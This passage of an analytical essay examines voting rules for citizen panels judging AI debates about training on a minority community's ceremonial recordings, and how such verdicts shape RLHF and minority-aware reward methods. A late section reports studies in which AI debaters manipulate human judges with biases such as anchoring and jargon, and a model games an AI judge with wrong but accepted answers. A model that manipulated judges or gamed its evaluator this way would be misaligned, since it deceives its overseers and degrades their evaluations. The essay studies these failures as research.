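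Reading a debate may even make some judges more attached to their original view. In the experiments by Carro and colleagues, it pushed AI judges further towards the beliefs they had been assigned. In the three-judge panels, the share of correct answers rose from 91.2% to 97.1% among judges assigned the true belief and fell from 10.9% to 3.9% among those assigned the false one. If people reacted the same way to the debate about the recordings, the community's members would have to persuade the panel afterwards, during its discussion.

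If members of the community are to answer the AI debater arguing for yes, organisers should at least keep both debaters' turns short, so that the AIs don't drown the members out. Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI systems lost their advantage over coached human debaters when the systems had to write messages of human length at human speed.

### Raising the threshold to 80%

Under an 80% rule, an answer needs 40 votes. "Yes" reaches 40 in about one in 700 plain lotteries and about one in 12,000 lotteries with five reserved seats. "No" almost never reaches it. The default therefore decides nearly every time. The community gets what most of its members want if training is currently forbidden, but does not if training is already under way.

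If 90% of people outside the community favoured training, the threshold would protect the community much less, and yes would pass in 97% of plain lotteries. Reserving five seats would lower this to 77%, because those five members would often cast nearly half of the 11 votes needed to block an answer. Reserving ten would lower it to 11%. Under majority rule, even ten reserved seats would hardly matter, since yes would still average 37 votes.

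Reserved seats and a high threshold therefore strengthen each other, as long as the default suits the community. They also give a lot of power to whoever fills those seats. With ten seats for 2% of the population, a united delegation needs only one ally to block an answer that nearly everyone else supports.

Discussion could weaken the threshold, because members may stop deciding independently. Suppose a panel begins with 30 votes for yes and 20 for no, and its members switch as often as the identical AI judges did in Carro and colleagues' panels of three. Ordinary discussion would move the vote to about 33 to 17, and an instruction to reach consensus would move it to about 39 to 11, one vote short of 80%. Panels of 50 people may behave differently, but if the facilitator pushes for consensus before testing for 80%, some of the votes may come from people who have merely given in. A secret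 ballot before the discussion would at least show how many votes had shifted.

### One holdout

If training is currently forbidden, a consensus rule lets a single member of the community block it, but only if the lottery seats that person. A plain draw of 50 people includes no one from the community 36% of the time, and includes at least one member who opposes training 60% of the time. If each opponent from the community has a 50% chance of giving way, at least one holds out in only 36% of draws. Reserving five seats for the community raises that to 95%.

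When the other judges split 60 to 40, this protection is mostly redundant, because about 20 of them also oppose training and any one of them can block it. It matters more when 90% of the others are in favour. With a plain lottery, if the few opponents outside the community all give way, Yes fails 36% of the time when any judge can block it and 3% of the time under the 80% rule. With five reserved seats, it fails 95% of the time when any judge can block it and 23% of the time under the 80% rule.

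If training is already under way, stopping it requires everyone's agreement. Thirty supporters would have to accept the loss of the recordings, and if each had a 5% chance of refusing, the chance that all 30 would accept would be only 21%. This estimate might be too pessimistic, since many supporters may have little at stake. Someone who thinks the model should learn from a funeral song may still accept a model that doesn't.

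### The community's own ballot

Under separate consent, the number of seats hardly matters. Only 10% of the community favours training, so its members would reject it in a ballot, and training that is now forbidden would stay forbidden even if the panel voted 50 to 0 for yes.

If training is already under way, the outcome depends on how the rule is worded. If the rule requires consent only for an answer that changes current practice, the community's agreement would count only after the panel voted to stop the training, which would happen just 8% of the time under a plain lottery. Pine asks for the stronger standard of free, prior, informed and continued consent for as long as a project lasts, including before anyone releases a model. Under that standard, a refusal would also end training that had already begun.

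If consent is withdrawn, a developer can stop training and take down a model that runs on its own computers, but it can't recall every copy of a model it has published for download. Pine warns that open licences make the original harm worse by making the data easy for others to reuse. The organisers should therefore obtain consent before release, even if they allow some training to continue during the debate.

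A veto would harm other people less here than in the debate about wind turbines, where they would pay more for electricity. If the community refuses, the developer loses one source of data and some learners may get a worse language tool. The case for a veto would be weaker if the recordings were the only way to build something that many people outside the community urgently needed.

### A report after the verdict

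If the panel votes for training, opponents can publish a minority report, but the training can still begin the next morning. A promise to review the verdict in a few years would help little, because other people might already have copies of the model by then. The organisers could delay permission for six months and require the developer to reply to the report in writing before it uses any recordings. This would give the community more time but hold up the developer's work.

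If training is already under way and the panel fails to stop it, a report that only repeats the arguments against it will probably achieve nothing. A list of specific recordings to leave out, with reasons, would be easier to act on. The Library of Congress uses something similar in an online collection made with the Passamaquoddy Tribe of Maine. Communities write its TK Labels, which mark culturally sensitive material and advise people how to use and credit it. The opponents could attach such labels to the funeral songs and ask the developer to exclude them, though labels don't compel anyone to comply.

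This would also let dissenters propose something that neither debater offered. The debate was about the recordings as a whole, but a community might be happy to share a harvest song and refuse to share a recording of a funeral.

### Results side by side

The table gives the chance that training goes ahead, assuming that 60% of people outside the community and 10% of people in it would vote yes. Organisers draw the panel by a plain lottery, except where the table lists reserved seats. "Block" means preventing a change from the default.

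| Rule | If training is now forbidden | If training is under way | Who can block | What the community gains | What others lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 87% | 92% | 25 members | One seat or none in 74% of draws | Nothing |
| Majority with 5 reserved seats | 73% | 81% | 25 members; the five need 20 allies | Five voices, and a yes vote lower by 2 on average | Equal chances of serving: a community member's chance is 5.4 times anyone else's |
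| Majority with 10 reserved seats | 44% | 56% | 25 members; the ten need 15 allies | Ten voices, and a yes vote lower by 4.5 on average | The same, but 12 times |
| 80% rule | 0.1% | Almost 100% | 11 members | Protection only if training is now forbidden | Most changes that a majority wants |
| Consensus | Only if every opponent gives way | Unless every supporter gives way | Any member | A veto on new training, if someone from the community is seated and holds out | Any decision that a single member refuses to accept |
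| Separate consent | Never | 92%, or never if continued training also needs consent | For new training, most of the community or 25 panel members | Control over new training, and over current training if consent must continue | Use of the recordings without the community's agreement |
| Majority with a minority report | 87% | 92% | 25 members | Published reasons, and time if the permission is delayed | Time spent waiting and replying |

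For this community, separate consent is the strongest protection if it covers training that has already begun. If training is under way, ten reserved seats are the next strongest, because they at least make it realistic to stop the training. If training is forbidden, the 80% rule protects the community better than ten reserved seats do and keeps everyone's chance of serving equal. That ranking depends on how the rest of the population divides, since an 80% rule stops almost nothing when 90% of other people agree.

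### When the community is divided

The results change if 55% of the community wants the training. Some might want a tool to help their children learn the language, while others regard the ceremonies as sacred. A panel chosen by plain lottery then votes yes 90% of the time, and reserving five seats for the community lowers that only to 89%. The seats still improve the discussion, because there is a 93% chance that the five people in them disagree. In the original case, there is a 59% chance that all five oppose training, so the panel could easily think the community was unanimous.

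Such a division is plausible. According to the United Nations (2026), members of First Nations communities in Canada are leading a project to build voice AI for Indigenous languages on the principle that communities should control their own data. A voter could oppose a company's use of ceremonial recordings and still want AI in the language, so the developer could not tell from a plain no whether the voter objected only to that use or to any AI in the language.

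Separate consent offers less protection when the community is divided. If 55% voted in favour, the community's ballot would approve the training even if the families whose relatives sing on the recordings were among the 45% who lost. Pine suggests that developers check whether the speakers they consult have the authority to share what belongs to the community. For some ceremonies, that authority may lie with a family or a group of elders rather than a majority of speakers. The organisers could let those people withhold particular recordings before the ballot and ask everyone else only about the rest. They would have to ask the community who holds that authority, and people might disagree about that too.

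### When organisers protect the wrong people

Suppose the recordings come from a festival that two peoples attended. The organisers reserve five panel seats for speakers of the language named on the box, but the ceremonies belong to a neighbouring people. That people also makes up 2% of the population, and nine in ten of its members would oppose the training. If the five speakers think like the rest of the population, the chance that the panel approves the training goes back up to 88%.

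The same mistake could do more damage under separate consent. The speakers would vote 60% in favour, and the developer could announce that the community had agreed. The people whose ceremonies the developer used would have to challenge a permission that seemed to come from those entitled to give it.

Inviting groups to come forward before the draw would not help people who don't know that the recordings exist. The Passamaquoddy were once in this position, according to the Maine Secretary of State's online atlas. Harvard's Peabody Museum originally held wax cylinder recordings of the tribe made in 1890, and the Library of Congress received them in the 1970s. The Passamaquoddy learned about the recordings only in the 1980s, and discovered that sacred material, including a funeral ceremony, had been open to the public for years. Their communities now control how the recordings are presented.

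Debate organisers would therefore have to trace where the recordings came from before reserving seats or preparing a ballot. If they can't identify the people in some recordings, they should exclude those recordings from the question, so that a yes applies only to material whose owners had a chance to answer.

### When the community wants the change

In the original case, most of the community wants to prevent something. Suppose instead that the community wants a speech model built from its recordings for its own school, and the region would have to pay. Ninety per cent of the community supports the proposal, but only 40% of other people do. The proposal passes 8% of the time under a plain lottery, 19% with five reserved seats and 44% with ten. Under an 80% rule, it almost never passes. Separate consent doesn't help either, because the community's agreement can't replace the panel's.

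Australia's 2023 referendum on an Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander Voice, a proposed body to advise parliament, shows how this can happen outside an AI debate. To pass, the proposal needed a majority of votes nationally and in most of the six states. *Detailed analysis of the 2023 Voice to Parliament Referendum* (2023) reports that 39.9% voted yes and that no state had a majority in favour, so the proposal would also have failed on the national vote alone. Yet *Indigenous Australians supported Voice referendum by large margins* (Beaumont, 2023) cites an average yes vote of 63% at polling places in areas where at least half the population was Indigenous, and a poll that put support among Indigenous Australians at 59%. The polling-place figure includes some non-Indigenous voters, but it is close to the poll result.

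Reserved seats could help the community get its school model by giving it more chances to persuade the other judges. With five reserved seats, support among the other 45 judges would have to rise by 5.6 points for the expected vote to be evenly split. The organisers could also take part of the question away from the panel. Levitsky notes that federalism protects local majorities from national ones. A language community may be scattered across a region, but the same principle could let it decide who may use its ceremonies, wherever its members live. The panel would then vote only on whether other people should pay for the school model, and if it refused, the community could still look for money elsewhere.

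## When panel verdicts are used to train AI systems

An AI company that rewards its system for giving answers like the winning ones might collect thousands of verdicts on many subjects. A small community might hope to benefit, since new panels keep forming and some will include its members.

Under majority rule, a small minority's position will rarely win if a large majority of other people oppose it. Suppose 1,000 panels of 40 people each judge a debate between wind power and grazing. After the debate, every member of the herding community favours grazing, and 70% of people outside it favour wind power. About 550 of the panels will include at least one herder. Wind power will win 99.4% of the time on panels with no herder and 98.2% of the time on panels with two, so grazing will win only about ten of the 1,000 debates.

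### How training enlarges a majority

In the usual method, the company first builds a reward model, a program that scores answers according to what people preferred. It then adjusts the AI system to give high-scoring answers, with a penalty for moving too far from its earlier behaviour. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, survey what this does to disagreement. For a choice between two answers, the gap between their scores is the logarithm of the odds that a judge prefers the first, and training changes the system's behaviour as follows:

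new odds = old odds × exp(β × score gap)

A weaker penalty means a larger β. In the example, wind power gets 68.6% of all individual votes, so the gap is ln(0.686 ÷ 0.314), or 0.78. If β is 1, a system that starts out undecided will favour wind power 69% of the time. If β is 5, it will do so 98% of the time, and a community whose side got 31% of the judges' votes will be favoured in only 2% of the system's answers.

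Companies often start from a more lopsided figure because, as Halpern and colleagues note, many prominent systems keep only the majority's choice on each comparison and discard the split. If 99% of panel verdicts go to wind power, the gap is 4.6, and the system favours wind power 99% of the time even if β is 1.

Experiments with simulated raters show that a single reward model can fit a small group badly. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, mixed two groups with different tastes. When the groups were equally large, the model predicted the second group's choices correctly 70% of the time. When the first group was ten times as large, this fell to 42%, which is worse than chance, while accuracy for the larger group was 72%. Chakraborty and colleagues also proved that the gap between what a group wants and what it gets has a minimum size, which grows as the group's share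 shrinks.

A reward model trained on pooled preferences can serve some groups worse than others even when the groups are the same size. Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, simulated three groups of 20 raters who wanted concise, detailed or technical answers. One pooled reward model agreed with the best-served group 56% of the time and with the other two 40% and 41% of the time. Using separate reward models raised the three figures to between 64% and 73%.

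### Whom the debaters learn to persuade

The debaters can learn from the verdicts too. If the 40 panel members were lined up from the most to the least willing to accept wind power, the debater for wind power would have to persuade people along the line until it had enough votes. Its reward therefore depends on the last vote it needs.

| Rule | Vote that decides whether wind power passes | Who usually casts it |
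|---|---|---|
| Majority | The 21st member in line | Someone near the middle of the general population |
| 80% rule | The 32nd | A sceptic, but rarely a herder |
| Consensus | The 40th | The firmest opponent, often a herder if the panel has one |
| Separate consent | The 21st panel member, and the 201st of the 400 herders | A middling panel member and a middling herder |

Under majority rule, herders' votes hardly affect what the debaters learn. Two herders who vote together change the verdict only when 19 or 20 of the other 38 panel members support wind power, which happens 1.5% of the time in the example. If town dwellers care more about an unspoilt view than about bad winters, the debater for grazing will learn to talk about the view.

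An 80% rule makes the debater for wind power try to persuade sceptics, while its opponent needs only nine votes to block. If grazing is the default and a blocked vote counts as a win for the debater defending it, that debater can ignore the 31 members who are hardest to persuade. If a blocked vote counts as a draw, whichever debater is behind will aim for a draw.

A consensus rule gives the last opponent more attention, but not necessarily better arguments. The debater can answer her objection or make her look selfish to the 39 people waiting for her to agree. If she gives in, the debater earns the same reward either way. Outnumbered AI judges often gave in when told to agree.

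Separate consent is the only one of these rules that always rewards the debater for persuading ordinary herders, even when no herders are on the panel. The debater can still ignore the 199 herders whose votes it doesn't need. The community must also vote each time, which herders might accept for one important question but not for thousands of training debates.

### When style changes the verdict

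An AI debater trained to win might learn tricks as well as arguments. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested four such tricks on human judges. In debates about four detective stories with known solutions, one AI debater accused the culprit and another accused an innocent suspect. Each debater described the case, then made its accusation, then replied. The judges had not read the story, so they depended on the debaters for the facts, much as a town dweller would in a debate about herding.

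Liu and colleagues then rewrote one side's later speeches to exploit a known weakness in human judgment. Some versions kept returning to the first information given (anchoring), and others used faulty logic, professional jargon or extra length. They wrote two versions of each trick for each side of each story. Adding four unaltered debates brought the total to 68. Each of 369 people judged one debate and earned a bonus for naming the culprit.

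The tricks moved judges towards the side that used them by 8.6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.9 to 14.2. Estimates for the individual tricks ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant alone. Speaking order mattered more. Judges were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. (In the moral debates that Carro and colleagues ran with an AI judge, the second speaker had the advantage.)

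A panel can magnify a shift of this size. If each of 40 members has an even chance of voting for wind power, wind power wins a majority 44% of the time. If a trick raises each member's chance to 58.6%, it wins about 83% of the time. Collecting more verdicts does not help, because every panel leans the same way.

Only 30% of judges could tell which side had used a trick. Of those judges, 48% chose that side, compared with 63% of the others, although careful readers may be more likely both to notice a trick and to resist it. A herder would probably notice when a debater uses impressive terms for pasture management to hide a weak argument, but most town dwellers would not. I therefore expect tricks about an unfamiliar community to work better than tricks about everyday life, though Liu and colleagues did not test this.

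Two features of the study limit what we can conclude from it about training. Liu and colleagues kept only manipulated debates that had changed the verdict of at least one AI model, which may have made the effect larger. They also told the debaters which tricks to use, so they did not show that debaters would discover the tricks on their own.

A simpler experiment makes such discovery plausible. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) rewarded small models for mathematics solutions that an AI judge accepted. In one run, the judge's acceptance rate rose from 57% to 91% while the model's accuracy fell from 33% to 25%. One accepted solution was correct until its last step, which added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31. Judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones were fooled less. The experiment had no opponent to point out errors. Kenton and colleagues found that adding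 one keeps a judge reliable for longer, but an opponent helps only if the judge can recognise a good correction, and the panel may not be able to do that on questions about herding.

### What a failed vote teaches the system

A voting rule protects the herders in training only if the company records the rule's results sensibly. In the example, wind power reaches 80% on about 80 of the 1,000 panels, and grazing almost never does. The other 920 or so panels reach no verdict. The table shows how much the training outcome depends on what the company does with those panels, again for a system that starts out undecided.

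| What the company records | Wind power's share of the labels | Wind power's share of the system's answers if β is 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Every member's vote | 69% | 98% |
| Majority verdicts | 99% | Almost 100% |
| 80% rule, failed votes left out | 100% | Almost 100% |
| 80% rule, failed votes as ties | 54% | 69% |
| 80% rule, failed votes counted for a default of grazing | 8% | Almost 0% |

Leaving out failed votes removes the evidence of disagreement. The system is then trained on 80 wins for wind power and none for grazing, so it learns to favor wind power even more strongly than it would under majority rule. Counting each failed vote as half a win for each side, the usual treatment of ties, keeps the system much closer to undecided. The same choice arises under a consensus rule, where even fewer votes succeed.

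Training should also account for refusals when a minority's separate consent is required. Suppose a panel approves turbines, the herders refuse, and the company deletes the verdict. The system may still learn from debates about other hills, where nobody objected, that turbines are a good idea, and then recommend them for the herders' hills. The company should instead record the refusal as a win for the side that argued for leaving the hills alone, or train the system to refer such questions to the community.

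A minority report is text, so it can't serve directly as a score. But the company could reward the system for stating the dissenters' main objection whenever it gives the majority's answer. The answer would then include the herders' reasons, though the recommendation would stay the same.

### Keeping the disagreement

A company can also try to preserve the split in a panel's votes. Jury Learning did this in 2022 by forecasting each juror's vote separately. In 2025, Halpern and colleagues applied the idea to training with a small set of reward models whose combined choices match the share of people who prefer each answer. The company can then show users several answers or pick one at random in those proportions.

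Choosing an answer at random works better for a request for a poem than for advice on land use. A regional government that asked the system ten times would get "wind power" about seven times and "grazing" about three times, and could act on whichever answer it preferred. Showing both answers with their levels of support would be more honest, but it still wouldn't distinguish herders from the rest of the 31%.

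Vote shares also don't show how much people care. Halpern and colleagues give the example of one answer worth 2 to everyone and another worth 3 to half the population and 1 to the rest. The averages are equal, but someone concerned about the losers would prefer the first. They report that one comparison per person cannot identify such cases, because an indifferent population and a bitterly divided one can produce the same even split. Two comparisons are enough under certain conditions. Organisers could therefore have each panel judge at least two related debates, or ask members how strongly they object.

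### Rewarding the worst-off group

Chakraborty and colleagues proposed a more radical change, which is to judge the system by the group it serves worst:

maximise over π the minimum over g of E[r_g(x, y)]

Here π is the system's policy, or way of answering, and r_g(x, y) is the reward group g gives to answer y on question x. E is the average over questions and answers. The full formula also includes the penalty for moving away from earlier behaviour. The algorithm sorts raters into groups with similar preferences and builds a reward model for each. At every training step, it finds the group with the lowest expected reward and adjusts the policy to raise that group's reward.

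By the smaller group's standards, the trained system's answers beat the original model's 56% to 60% of the time on three datasets, compared with 45% or 46% after ordinary training on data with a ten-to-one majority. The larger groups lost nothing. But at least some of these preferences were easy to combine. In another test, the majority wanted cheerful film reviews and the minority wanted short ones, and a review can be both. It is harder to satisfy groups whose needs conflict, such as two groups that need the same hill.

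The invented scores below, out of 10, show what the rule might do with the grazing question.

| Answer | Herders (2%) | Poor households (20%) | Everyone else (78%) | Average person | Worst-off group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wind power first | 1 | 6 | 8 | 7.5 | 1 |
| Grazing first | 9 | 3 | 5 | 4.7 | 3 |
| Turbines on two hills and a guaranteed winter corridor | 6 | 5 | 7 | 6.6 | 5 |

Ordinary training would favour wind power, which has the highest average score, while the worst-off-group rule would favour the compromise. A system in training can give the compromise as its answer even though neither debater proposed it. But the company would need to ask people about the compromise, because votes on the other two answers don't show how people would score it.

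### Can a small group then dictate to everyone?

Critics can point out that the rule gives 400 herders priority over 19,600 other people. Suppose wind power scores 1 for herders and 6 and 8 for the other two groups, as in the table, while another plan scores 1.1 for herders and 2 for each of the other groups. Under the rule, the other plan wins because it scores 0.1 points higher for herders, even though it scores 4 and 6 points lower for the other groups.

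One reply to the charge of dictatorship is that the herders don't choose the answer. They would most like "grazing first", but the rule rejects it because poor households would then be the worst-off group. A group has priority only while it is the worst off, so its priority is weaker than a veto. This is a good reply to the charge, but it doesn't justify the plan that scores 1.1, 2 and 2.

Softer rules avoid that result. *TriAlign* (2026) supplements the usual average with a term based on Nash welfare, the product of the groups' rewards. Wind power scores 48 (1 × 6 × 8) on the product alone, well above the other plan's 4.4. The compromise scores highest, at 210.

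*APPA* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2026) instead changes each group's weight during training according to how well the system has served it so far. If two groups have past scores of 0.6 and 0.8, the first gets about 7.4 times the weight of the second, but the second still counts. Srewa and colleagues compared this method with a plain average of the groups and with the worst-off-group rule, using opinion surveys and three small models. Their method improved the worst-off group's result by up to 28% compared with the plain average. In one test, the worst-off-group rule did slightly better than their method for the worst-off group (0.294 against 0.285) but clearly worse on average (0.434 against 0.499). In another test, with the smallest model, the worst-off-group rule did better on average.

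These replies still require someone to define the groups and put their rewards on a common scale. A group that claims every answer but its own is unbearable will gain influence under any of these rules. And herders benefit only if they count as a group. For their groups, Srewa and colleagues used countries and broad categories such as Protestants and conservatives. If 20 of 1,000 raters were herders, software that sorts raters by their choices would probably put them in a larger group that likes open landscapes.

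### AI models in place of missing members

A separate reward model for herders needs judgments from herders. If each of 10,000 training debates needed one herder's judgment, the 400 herders would have to judge 25 debates each. Having an AI model play a herder would take far less human effort, and the model could also sit on panels that drew no herders.

The evidence suggests that models imitate small groups poorly. In *Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities*, Rennard and Xypolopoulos (2026) compared eight models' answers with real answers from 15 large American surveys. They asked the models to answer as people with two traits, such as Black Republicans, of whom a single survey may contain about thirty. In 75% to 82% of cases, the model's errors looked as if it had used only one of the traits. The models most often dropped race and religion, the traits that affected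 real opinions most. Telling a model to take both traits into account didn't help.

Other tests had similar results. In *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026), replacing a simulated person's whole demographic identity changed a model's answers by less than 2% of their error. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) cites research from Singapore in which simulations were more accurate for young, male, Chinese and Christian people than for Malay people aged 35 to 44. These results all come from surveys, and a model given long interviews with herders might do better. But models have less material for imitating a small community if it has published little about itself.

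Adding more simulated herders would not fix this, because their mistakes coincide. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine AI models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate. If k judges make errors with an average correlation of φ, they are worth

k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

independent judges. The correlation was 0.39, so the nine were worth 2.2. On three sets of questions, the figure for the AI judges was between 2.2 and 2.5, while the comparable figure for people was between 4.0 and 5.8. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports that ten other AI judges were worth about 3.5, even when they agreed unanimously.

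Copies of one model are worse. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, found correlations between 0.66 and 0.97 when they asked the same model repeatedly. Even at 0.66, a thousand simulated herders would be equivalent to about one and a half independent judges. The tasks in that study had reference answers and the grazing debate does not, but a simulated herder can still be wrong about how herders would vote. A debater trained on such verdicts would learn to persuade simulated herders, even where real herders would vote differently.

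*Justice After Identity* (2026) raises another objection, that simulated people cannot take the place of real ones because people have "not only opinions but political standing". Better imitation would not remove this objection. Even a perfect forecast that most herders would accept turbines is not their consent, since they can still refuse.

Simulations could help more by showing where real herders' time matters most. In *Who Should We Listen to More?*, Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026) used an AI model to predict most people's preferences and collected human judgments where the model seemed to be doing worst. Their method can be adjusted to favor the average person, the worst-represented person, or a balance between the two. They tested it on invented user profiles, giving priority to a chosen group and to poorly represented people. In these tests, human labels for 20% of comparisons closed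 75% to 86% of the gap between training on AI labels alone and training on the true answers.

The method estimates a model's error by comparing it with other models, so it can miss mistakes that they all share. Suppose a model predicts a 70% chance that a herder prefers wind power. If the other models predict 10%, the estimated error is 0.45 and the debate goes to a real herder. If they also predict 70%, the estimated error is only 0.21 and the debate may never reach a herder, even if every herder would vote for grazing. A company should therefore also send herders some debates chosen at random. If each of the 400 herders judged one, their votes would be enough to show whether the simulated herders vote as real ones do.
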